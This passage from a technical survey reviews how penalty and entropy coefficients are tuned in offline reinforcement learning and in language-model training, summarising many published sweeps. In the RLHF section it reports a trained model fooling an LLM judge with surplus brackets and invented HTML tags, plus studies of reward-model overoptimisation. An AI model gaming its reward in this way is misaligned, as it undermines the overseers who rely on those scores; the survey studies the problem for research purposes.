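Behaviour cloning gained a lot from tuning. It often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons, but in JumpStart it finished around the middle on the continuous tasks. The data for each Atari game came from a single strong policy, and a score of 1 means matching that policy. BCP had the highest IQM on Atari (0.99), followed by plain behaviour cloning (0.95), CQL (0.91) and Decision Transformer (0.84), while BCQ scored only 0.05. There is little to gain from departing from a strong policy's data, so algorithms that never try to do so perform well.

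Omi and colleagues then found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after removing outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The 92% depends on how wide the search was, since learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 and some of those values are bound to fail. The best quarter matters more when comparing two well-tuned algorithms, and there a lucky seed can matter as much as a better λ, although running extra seeds does not replace a search.

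Choosing the top results of a sweep could have inflated the tuned scores. To check, the researchers took a setting at the 95th percentile for each combination and retrained it with five seeds. The overall scores were nearly identical to the averages of the best quarter, and the rankings on continuous tasks agreed closely (τ = 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap).

Most of the gain in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms on continuous tasks took longer to settle. A researcher can therefore find a good setting for every algorithm and still rank them wrongly, because the small gains that remain are as large as the differences between algorithms. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, although scores kept rising. The ranking may have settled sooner there because only five algorithms ran on Atari and some of the gaps between their scores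 were wide.

### Which hyperparameters mattered

For each algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues measured the absolute rank correlation between each hyperparameter's value and the score. On continuous tasks, the most influential hyperparameter for ReBRAC was the coefficient that keeps the policy near the data, and for CQL it was the threshold that controls the penalty on value estimates. Both control how much the algorithm relies on estimates outside the data.

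λ was not always the most important hyperparameter, though. The discount factor mattered most for BCQ, and the size of the network for Decision Transformer. On Atari the learning rate came first for every algorithm. It accounted for 56% of the total correlation for CQL, against 12% for the coefficient. As in the PPO experiments by Eimer and colleagues, the most influential hyperparameter also often changed from one task to another.

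Rank correlation can understate the importance of λ. If scores are poor at both ends of the range and good in the middle, as in the single-decision example, the rise and fall partly cancel, so a coefficient with a sharp optimum could appear to have little effect.

The search ranges were wide, with ReBRAC's two coefficients each running from 0.00001 to 1. To check whether the best settings lay near the limits, the researchers compared how often the best settings and the rest had at least one hyperparameter within 5% of either end of its range. The median difference across algorithms was only 0.1 percentage points, though CQL's was 4.8. The check is fairly blunt, because CQL has ten tuned hyperparameters and about 65% of random settings would have at least one near an edge by chance. It could easily miss a single coefficient whose best value lies outside the range.

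### The choice of datasets

Even with well-tuned algorithms, the winner depended on the datasets. ACT came first over all 57 continuous datasets, but when Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets, an algorithm other than ACT won on both measures in 24% of the subsets with 12 datasets and 15% of those with 20. The main continuous-control comparison in the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets. By searching through the subsets, Omi and colleagues also found one on which Decision Transformer won clearly and another on which BCQ did.

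Rankings also carried over poorly between datasets from different sources, such as human operators, trained policies and scripted controllers. The average τ between sources was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Both numbers are low, partly because some groups contain only four to eight datasets. The rankings should change with the source if the best λ depends on the quality and variety of the data, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

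### One default for every dataset

Few users can run 50 trials, so a good default would be valuable. Omi and colleagues built one for each algorithm from their sweeps. They pooled the best 10% of trials from each training task, then took the median value of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each categorical one. They tested the defaults of six algorithms on 25 tasks that they had not used to choose them.

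| Settings | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Existing defaults of a software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults transferred from other tasks | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on each task | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults recovered about half of the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task. A researcher who fully tunes a new method but leaves the baseline on library defaults could therefore report a very large gain that has nothing to do with the new method. Transferred defaults would make the comparison fairer, but the remaining gap of 0.23 is larger than many of the differences between algorithms.

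The researchers also asked whether each default value fell in the region that contained 80% of the good values on an unseen task. The transferred defaults fell there in 61% to 83% of cases, depending on the algorithm, and the library defaults in 33% to 63%. A value drawn at random from the search range fell there in 52% to 63% of cases, so some library defaults were worse than a random draw.

These results support using one default as a starting point, but they do not show that one λ will suit every dataset. The method picks each hyperparameter separately, so it cannot keep pairs of values that work well only together, such as λ and a matching learning rate. The held-out tasks came from the same suite as the others, and a default may well do worse on a new robot. The results are averaged over six algorithms, so they do not show whether the algorithms rank in the same order with the transferred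 defaults as with full tuning.

### Counting the test episodes

In JumpStart, a full search on one dataset uses 200 policies and 100 test episodes each, or 20,000 episodes. That is reasonable for learning what an algorithm can do, but hardly anyone could run so many tests on a real machine. Jackson and colleagues ask instead how well each algorithm does when the user can afford only a few episodes. They distinguish four problems that papers often run together:

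- Zero-shot: the researcher trains one policy and deploys it without any tests.
- Selection before deployment: the researcher trains several policies, tests them for a limited number of episodes and deploys the best.
- Selection after deployment: the researcher deploys one of several policies and switches between them according to how they perform in use.
- Offline-to-online: the deployed policy continues to learn from new data.

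They argue that most published results implicitly belong to selection before deployment, but with no stated limit on the testing. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each of its hyperparameters that stays the same on every dataset. ReBRAC with one range of λ for mazes and another for walking robots would count as two methods. This rule removes the advantage of adjusting the range to each task, and it penalises an unnecessarily wide range, since more of the policies drawn from it will be bad.

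Their procedure first trains 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's range, and records many test episodes for each. It then simulates a user who has only eight of the 20. A bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, picks which policy to test next. It favours policies with high average returns so far and gives a bonus to those with few tests. Each test gives the return of one episode. After each test, the procedure records the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. It repeats the simulation 500 times with different draws of eight and plots the average of these returns against the number of test episodes.

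The curves can cross. Suppose every setting of method A produces a policy worth 70, and the eight settings of method B produce policies worth 20, 30, ..., 90. A user who can't run tests picks a setting at random and gets 70 from A or an average of 55 from B. A user who can run enough tests finds B's best policy and gets 90. Reporting only the best score after unlimited testing would make B look better for both users.

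Jackson and colleagues compared ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all nine. ReBRAC had the highest score at some number of test episodes on five datasets and IQL on four, so which algorithm looked best depended on the dataset and sometimes on the number of episodes. On datasets other than simulated walking and running, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning at any number of episodes. The papers that introduced them had tested them only on simulated walking and running.

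More testing sometimes made the choice worse. On one Hopper dataset, several ReBRAC policies had mediocre returns on average but very high returns occasionally. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose five policies always return 60, and three others return 100 in 30% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 44. A policy chosen at random from the eight returns 54 on average. After one test of each, there is a 66% chance that at least one erratic policy has returned 100 and looks best, so picking the policy with the highest score gives an expected return of only 49. Further tests correct the mistake. The drop was larger when the bandit had more policies to choose from, so training policies at many values of λ can hurt a user who can test each of them only once.

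The procedure also gave a different result for a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which replaces ReBRAC's copying penalty with IQL's weighted version. Its curve was above ReBRAC's throughout on six of the nine datasets and below it throughout on one. On two datasets it did better even with few test episodes, although it had more hyperparameters to search. This is more convincing evidence for an algorithm than a higher score after unlimited tuning.

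Twenty policies is a small sample of the policies a method can produce, and all 500 simulations draw from the same 20. The confidence intervals therefore cover the variation from which eight policies the user gets and how the tests turn out, but not the variation from training a new set of 20. The rankings in JumpStart were still shifting after 50 trials, so rankings based on 20 trained policies are probably rough.

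Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) had already drawn attention to unreported testing in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*. They plotted each algorithm's performance against the number of policies the researcher evaluates online, and found that behaviour cloning did best when that number was small. This is probably because behaviour cloning has no λ that can ruin its performance, and most of its settings give similar policies. According to Jackson and colleagues, this analysis assumes that each evaluation gives a precise estimate of a policy's true performance, so a budget of eight evaluations might mean hundreds of episodes. Distractor policies would not show up in such an analysis, because an accurate average identifies them at once.

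### Choosing λ without the environment

In the strictest setting, the researcher cannot run any tests and has to choose λ from the data. Paine and colleagues studied this in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 2,560 policies with three algorithms on ten continuous-control tasks and found that performance varied a lot with the hyperparameters. They then ranked the policies using fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a new value network to predict the return of one fixed policy from the dataset. The ranking was often good.

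The new network has no better evidence about unseen actions than the original one, so it can overestimate the value of policies that choose them. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that Paine and colleagues saw substantial overestimation on several tasks. They also note that fitted Q-evaluation does not show when its estimates are unreliable, and that it has its own hyperparameters, which Paine and colleagues tuned online.

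Fellows and colleagues propose a method called TOReL that uses learned models of the environment instead. It trains an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next state and reward from the data. It chooses the ensemble's own hyperparameters by minimising the sum of two quantities:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{V}}_{\text{disagreement between the networks}}$$

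The error and the disagreement should also be about equal. If the error is much larger, the networks make similar but wrong predictions, so their agreement is misleading. Once the ensemble is ready, TOReL trains a policy at each candidate setting, including each value of λ, runs it in the learned models and keeps the setting with the highest median return. The predicted returns do not have to be accurate, as long as better policies get higher ones.

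TOReL's predictions had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5 with true returns in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where the researchers also tested older methods, TOReL reached this standard on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and the other three methods on one, one and none. On all five datasets in that comparison, TOReL's settings did at least as well as the best settings picked by any of the older methods.

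They also found that, for tuning ReBRAC, the bandit of Jackson and colleagues needed 16,000 online samples to match TOReL on HalfCheetah and 36,000 on Hopper, and did not match it on Walker2d within the budget. If a sample is one step, 16,000 samples is only 16 full episodes on HalfCheetah, so avoiding them matters most where even a few trials are dangerous.

Offline selection is promising, but the correlation was not strong on ten of the 28 tasks, and the researchers left out error bars because repeating about 2,000 runs would have taken too much compute. λ may also be one of the harder hyperparameters to choose offline, because policies trained with a small λ move into regions with little data, where the learned models are least reliable. Disagreement between the networks can reveal this unreliability, but not if they all make the same mistake.

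Offline selection can also make comparisons between algorithms fairer. If researchers choose the settings of both the baseline and the new method from the data alone, they can test just the two chosen policies in the environment, so neither method benefits from extra testing.

### Adjusting λ during training, or removing it

Soft actor-critic adjusts its own λ to reach a target entropy, and an offline algorithm could do the same with a target distance from the data. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that the penalty fluctuated when they let its coefficient (which they call η) adjust itself, so they kept η fixed. Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The penalty adds up the differences from a model of the dataset's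 policy over all the steps.

Gao and colleagues give no measurements of the fluctuation. One plausible cause is that their value estimates include the penalty, so every change in λ changes the value network's targets. Soft actor-critic's value estimates also include its entropy bonus, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Automatic adjustment can work for diffusion policies, since DAC, a rival method that uses it, scored a total of 836 on nine movement datasets, against 852 for Gao and colleagues' method. The difference is less than two points per dataset, and they took DAC's scores from its original paper, so it is weak evidence for either approach.

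Smaller fixed values of λ generally gave better results, but too small a value hurt performance on a Walker dataset. In an ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with simpler policies and searched for a new λ for each. The diffusion model still did better, and the retuning makes it less likely that the gain came from a λ that suited only one kind of policy.

Im and colleagues try to do without the coefficient. They train a generative model on the dataset to turn random vectors into plausible actions, then use reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses the vector. Because every action still comes from the generative model, the policy should stay close to the data without a penalty.

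On three simulated tasks, the researchers swept the coefficient α from 0.01 to 300 for their method and for one with an ordinary penalty. The ordinary method's success rate had a sharp peak, while the new method's hardly changed. The peak is useful evidence of how sensitive offline algorithms can be. The flat curve is weaker evidence of robustness, because the new method has no α and the researchers multiplied its generative model's training loss by α instead. That loss trains a separate network, so changing α is much like changing that network's learning rate, and the test reveals little about how to balance reward against staying near the data.

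The method also fixes the balance in advance. If the dataset lacks a useful action, the generative model is unlikely to produce it, and there is no λ to lower. The method had the highest success rates on four real-robot tasks, each with 50 demonstrations and 20 test trials. The researchers compared it with two policies that only copied the data and with another method that steers a generative model. They did not include a penalty-based method, so the robot results do not show whether a well-chosen λ would have done better.

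## Experiments on language models: the KL penalty against a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot rate the hundreds of thousands of answers that a language model produces during training. Researchers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual method assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

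$$\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_1-r_2))}$$

so a score difference of 1 means a 73% chance. PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a KL penalty towards the model as it was before this stage. The spread of the scores differs between reward models, so the same λ in two papers can mean two quite different penalties.

The score is a proxy reward, and the judgement it stands in for is the gold reward. A reward model learns mostly from answers that the original model wrote, so its scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from that model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small language models on school mathematics and used another language model, which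 could see the correct solution, to judge each answer. Without a penalty, the trained model learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when it was trained without a penalty, and rose to 55.5% when it was trained with λ = 0.05.

When a simple rule, rather than the judge, checked the answers, the same λ made almost no difference to this model (72.4% correct, against 72.9% without a penalty) and lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The penalty is useful when the model can exploit errors in the reward, but otherwise it mostly slows learning.

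In OpenAI's 2022 work on training GPT-3 models to follow instructions, KL coefficients (λ) of 0 and 2 both did badly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. OpenAI also tried raising λ to stop a 1.3-billion-parameter model from getting worse at standard tests such as reading comprehension. Even λ = 2, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore the model's performance on these tests, and it cut the reward sharply. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better.

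### Choosing λ without the gold reward

The proxy reward is not useful for choosing λ, because a weaker penalty lets the policy reach a higher proxy reward whether or not the answers improve. Human ratings would be a better guide, but a sweep over six values produces six models to rate, and more if the best stopping point differs between them. Researchers often use a stronger language model as the judge instead. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final answers. Tuning λ with such a judge selects the value whose answers the judge rates highest, and users may prefer a different one.

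The accuracy of a reward model is hard to interpret, so high accuracy may not make the choice of λ less important. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the others as proxies, and trained policies with PPO and λ = 0. Kendall's τ between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.47, which means the two rankings agreed on about 73% of pairs. Some proxies with similar accuracy led to very different policies. Since λ was always 0, the experiment does not show how much of this difference a KL penalty would have removed.

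### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the shortage of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then used PPO to train language models against the smaller reward models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the gold reward and the smaller model's reward throughout training.

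The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The formula fails very close to d = 0.) The constant a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b changed smoothly with size, and larger reward models led to better gold scores.

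Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall in the gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward would keep rising as the proxy rose, on average by half as much.

When Gao and colleagues then varied λ, all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger λ only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised only the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore used λ = 0 in all their other experiments. The shared curve fits Müller and Cayci's theorem that stopping an idealised algorithm early has the same effect as a KL penalty.

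If this held generally, researchers would not need to sweep λ. They could train once without a penalty, save checkpoints along the way, and keep the one with the highest gold reward. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also note that PPO's clipping limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows the drift from the initial model even at λ = 0.

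Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that stopping early was not enough to match the penalty. They trained models of three sizes to answer general requests, stopped each run early, and tuned λ separately for each size. Adding the penalty raised the win rates against a set of reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, from 12.8% to 16.9%, from 21.7% to 27.6% and from 44.2% to 52.8%. Their version of GRPO makes only one update per batch, so clipping did not restrain their unpenalised runs as it does in PPO. This may explain the disagreement, though the models, reward models and learning rates also differed.

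### Different reward models, different coefficients

A more accurate reward model has fewer errors to exploit, so it should tolerate a smaller λ. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning λ was important for PPO's performance. When a 13-billion-parameter language model was trained against a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one trained on the same data, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all the tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

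They also compared PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with an average of 0.7. DPO also has a coefficient λ, and margins this small could well depend on how carefully each method's λ was tuned.

DPO rests on the softmax formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward that would make a particular policy optimal, and DPO puts this reward into the usual preference loss. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

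$$-\log\sigma(\lambda m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference model. The gradient that increases m is proportional to 1 − σ(λm), and it falls to a tenth of its initial size when λm reaches 3. This happens at m = 30 if λ = 0.1, and at m = 1,500 if λ = 0.002. A larger λ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, as it does in PPO, although values of λ are not interchangeable between the two algorithms.

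### A sweep that favoured the weakest penalty

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) sweeps λ in an online version of DPO. The policy writes two stories in response to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and DPO trains on the result before the policy writes more. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that compares two answers and writes its verdict as text. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, supplies the gold reward and agrees with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs.

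The experiments used λ = 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. Each policy's Elo rating came from the gold judge's verdicts. The peak rating rose from 357 at λ = 0.1 to 1,122 at λ = 0.002. On the usual Elo scale, a policy rated 765 points higher wins about 99% of comparisons.

The smallest λ tested did best, so the optimum may be lower still. Ratings generally rose as λ fell, but λ = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Without repeated seeds, it is hard to tell whether that reversal is real, but noise is unlikely to explain the overall trend.

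Both rewards improved as λ fell, so this sweep seems to have stayed on the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The policy's smoothed KL divergence peaked at only about 0.06 with λ = 0.1, compared with 0.89 with λ = 0.002. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, and the strongly penalised policies had barely changed. In longer runs, the smallest λ might have passed the peak of the curve and done worse than a larger one.

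The gold reward also has weaknesses. A policy that exploits a small judge may also be exploiting the gold reward, because both come from the same family of models and the small judges learned from the gold reward's labels. In one of the paper's other experiments, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. A larger λ might have preserved more variety, but that would not necessarily have raised the policy's Elo rating.

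The sweep matters for the paper's main comparison, between judges that give a verdict immediately and judges that reason first. The immediate judges produced better policies in seven of eight pairings, by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak. All these runs used λ = 0.02, and the sweep covered only an immediate judge. The sweep's ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they are not strictly comparable with these, but changing λ seems to have mattered several times as much as changing the kind of judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training (130 points on average, against 60), which might mean they needed a stronger penalty. The ranking of the judges could therefore change if λ were tuned separately for each.

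### Moving the reference

Another drawback of penalising divergence from the original model is that the penalty grows as the policy improves, until it cancels any further gain in reward. Some researchers therefore periodically replace the reference model with the current policy during training.

As with PPO's penalty towards the previous policy, the effect of the reward builds up over the stages. If every stage reaches its optimum, i stages with the reference reset between them lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with a coefficient of λ/i, so five stages at λ = 0.3 should produce the same policy as one long stage at λ = 0.06. If resets only weakened the penalty, a small fixed λ would work just as well as resetting.

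Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. They tuned λ separately for each method. On the smallest Pythia model, they tried values between 0.03 and 0.08 for the fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 for resets. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

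| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets did much better on three of the four models. On the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, resets beat every fixed λ the researchers tried. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering λ to λ/i in stage i, which should give the same optimum as resets at every stage. The declining λ did better than a fixed one but not as well as resets.

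They attribute the difference to the path training takes. When a stage runs long enough to settle, it tends to end in a region where small changes to the model hardly change its reward, and they found the reward model was also more accurate there. The next stage starts from that region and its penalty keeps the policy nearby, whereas with a declining λ the penalty still pulls towards the original model. The explanation is plausible, but their proof assumes a continuous range of actions, which language models do not have.

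Resets did not keep this advantage on general requests, where a tuned penalty with a fixed reference beat them at two of three model sizes (27.6% to 27.1% and 52.8% to 49.2%) and lost at the third (16.9% to 17.4%). The two half-point gaps are too small to mean much. Resets also need many more training steps, so a comparison at equal compute might favour the fixed reference.

None of these results contradicts Raychev and colleagues' preference for a small λ. In their sweep the policy stayed close to the original model, and a smaller λ mainly let it learn faster. Ackermann and colleagues trained until the reward model's errors mattered, and a moderate λ did better than no penalty. For the 1.5-billion model on general requests, the best fixed λ was 0.1, within a tested range of 0.03 to 0.15. For the 3-billion model, they tried only 0.05 and 0.1, so the better value was necessarily at the edge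 of the range.

Their own method, gradient regularisation, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. It did best at all three sizes, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The researchers tried at least as many coefficient values for the KL baseline as for the new method at each size, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The mathematics experiments are less convincing because the researchers reused coefficients from the earlier experiments for both methods. They also tried two learning rates for the new method but apparently only one for the KL penalty.

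### One baseline with two coefficients

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on the baseline's λ. The new algorithm, TPO, turns the scores of a group of answers into target probabilities and trains the policy to match them. Kaddour tested it by training a tiny language model from scratch to reverse a sequence of two kinds of token, with a reward only if the whole sequence is right. Random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10, so most groups of eight random answers contain no success.

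The table gives the percentage of wrong sequences after training, when every method trained on the same number of answers.

| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.04 | 9.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 48.7 |
| GRPO, λ = 0 | 78.1 | 83.8 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 38.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | over 95 |

With λ = 0.04, GRPO beats PPO at every length. With λ = 0, it loses to PPO at lengths 7 to 9, and neither learns anything useful at length 10. TPO beats both in either setting, but its lead over GRPO at length 7 is 8 points with the penalty and 76 without it. Some papers use GRPO without a penalty as their baseline, and doing so here would have made TPO's gain look much larger.

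Kaddour deliberately chose the stronger baseline, but tried no value of λ other than 0 and 0.04. The number of passes over each batch also affected the results. In a related test at length 8 with larger groups, GRPO's error was 37.6% with two passes, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen, while TPO's stayed below 2.3%. The main comparison used four passes. The best λ probably depends on the number of passes, since each extra pass moves the policy further from the one that generated the answers.

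Here the reward is exact, so the policy has no reward-model errors to exploit. The penalty instead keeps repeated passes over the same answers from moving the policy too far from the reference, which is the policy that generated the latest batch. Even groups with no successful answer help, because the penalty on them pulls the policy back after other groups have moved it. When Kaddour removed groups whose answers all had the same reward, GRPO's error in the larger-group test rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

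Kaddour also compared the two algorithms on language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. On a graph-colouring puzzle, GRPO scored close to zero with one of the models, while TPO scored about 0.96. Kaddour mentions a KL penalty, with λ = 0.001, only for the mathematics task, on which both algorithms ended with similar accuracy. GRPO therefore seems to have run without a penalty on the puzzle, so it is hard to know whether it failed because of the algorithm or because λ was 0.

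### Comparing curves instead of single scores

Comparing two equally good algorithms at one value of λ each can also mislead. For example, both might follow the same curve, with a = 1 and b = 0.5 in Gao and colleagues' formula.

| KL divergence from the initial policy | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0.00 |

If one algorithm's λ stops it at a KL divergence of 1 and the other's stops it at 4, the second appears 31% better. If the second instead reaches 25, it appears slightly worse. A fairer comparison is to train each algorithm at several values of λ and plot the reward against the KL divergence each run reached. By this measure, an algorithm is better if its curve is higher, regardless of the values of λ used.

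Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, the algorithm they introduced in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, at different values of λ (which they call τ). KLQ learns to predict the total reward that follows each choice of token, minus the KL penalty, and derives its policy from the predictions. The researchers trained language models of about a billion parameters to summarise posts and to reply in conversations. The curves for KLQ and PPO nearly coincided on both tasks. The differences looked like noise, since neither curve rose smoothly and they could not run many repeats. The hyperparameters had been tuned for PPO, so KLQ might improve with tuning of its own.

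A language model judge nonetheless preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's at every λ on both tasks. The evidence is thin, with 32 prompts per task. Each comparison also used the same λ for both algorithms, which can lead to different KL divergences, so some of KLQ's advantage could come from its position on the curve. But the preference may also reflect a real difference that the curves don't show. They plot the score from a reward model, which is a proxy, and two policies with the same proxy reward can differ in gold reward.

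Plotting reward against KL divergence works best for comparing algorithms that change the policy in similar ways. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of gold reward, but it needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement. This is partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

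## Experiments on language models: the entropy bonus in reasoning training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes a group of long answers to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final result with the known solution. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code on test cases. There is no reward model to exploit, so a KL penalty is less needed. The bigger worry is that the model settles too early on one way of solving problems, and the usual remedy is an entropy bonus.

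He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained models this way at the Chinese company Skywork AI, using a modified GRPO. They started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 57.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 57.8% to 72.8% for one with 32 billion. The average covers two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a set of programming problems.

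Researchers track the entropy of the model's choices, averaged over all the tokens it writes. An average of 0.2 corresponds to a 95/5 choice between two tokens at every position, although in practice the entropy is near zero at most positions and high at a few. A model that chose uniformly from the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, would have an entropy of 11.9.

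### Collapse and explosion

Training lowers entropy on its own. Each update raises the probability of the tokens in successful answers, so the model's answers to a question become more alike. Once they all earn the same reward, the reward no longer affects training on that question. This narrowing is called entropy collapse when it happens too early. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching documents. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and its learning stalled.

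A bonus that is too large causes an entropy explosion. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with λ = 0.005 (β in the paper), and this happened by step 40. At the start of an answer, a few sensible tokens had nearly all the probability before training, but afterwards it was spread almost uniformly over the vocabulary. The model then wrote meaningless strings.

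How quickly entropy falls also depends on settings other than λ. He and colleagues compared one, two and four gradient steps per batch of answers, with no entropy bonus. With one step, entropy declined gradually and accuracy kept improving. With two or four, entropy dropped to very small values early and accuracy no longer improved consistently. Sampling the training answers at a lower temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens, also brought entropy close to zero within about 100 steps. A λ that one group tuned with a single gradient step per batch may therefore be too small for another group that takes four.

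### Sweeps over fixed coefficients

The table combines the runs by He and colleagues (who write the coefficient as α) with those by Jiang and colleagues.

| Runs | λ = 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, early trial | – | – | collapse | entropy held up better, higher accuracy | – |
| He, later sweep | collapse | explosion | explosion | explosion | explosion |
| He, first mathematics dataset | – | – | entropy fell | – | – |
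| He, second mathematics dataset | – | – | entropy rose | – | – |
| Jiang | – | – | little effect | explosion | – |

In the later sweep, entropy rose sooner with larger λ. If a good fixed value existed there, it lay between 0.0001 and 0.0005, a range not tested in the sweep. In the early trial, 0.005 had worked best, which is at least ten times too large for the later setup. The later sweep started from a partly trained model, so the same project needed different coefficients at different stages.

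The two dataset runs differed only in their training problems, and both sets of problems were mathematical. Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2025), at the French company Mistral, saw a similar reversal in *Magistral*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with the same coefficient. Entropy fell when all the problems were mathematical and grew out of control when they added programming problems. They dropped the bonus and instead raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to between 26% and 28%, which lets unlikely tokens in good answers gain probability faster. They adjusted the limit by hand during training to keep entropy stable. The limit also needs tuning, but it worked well on both datasets.

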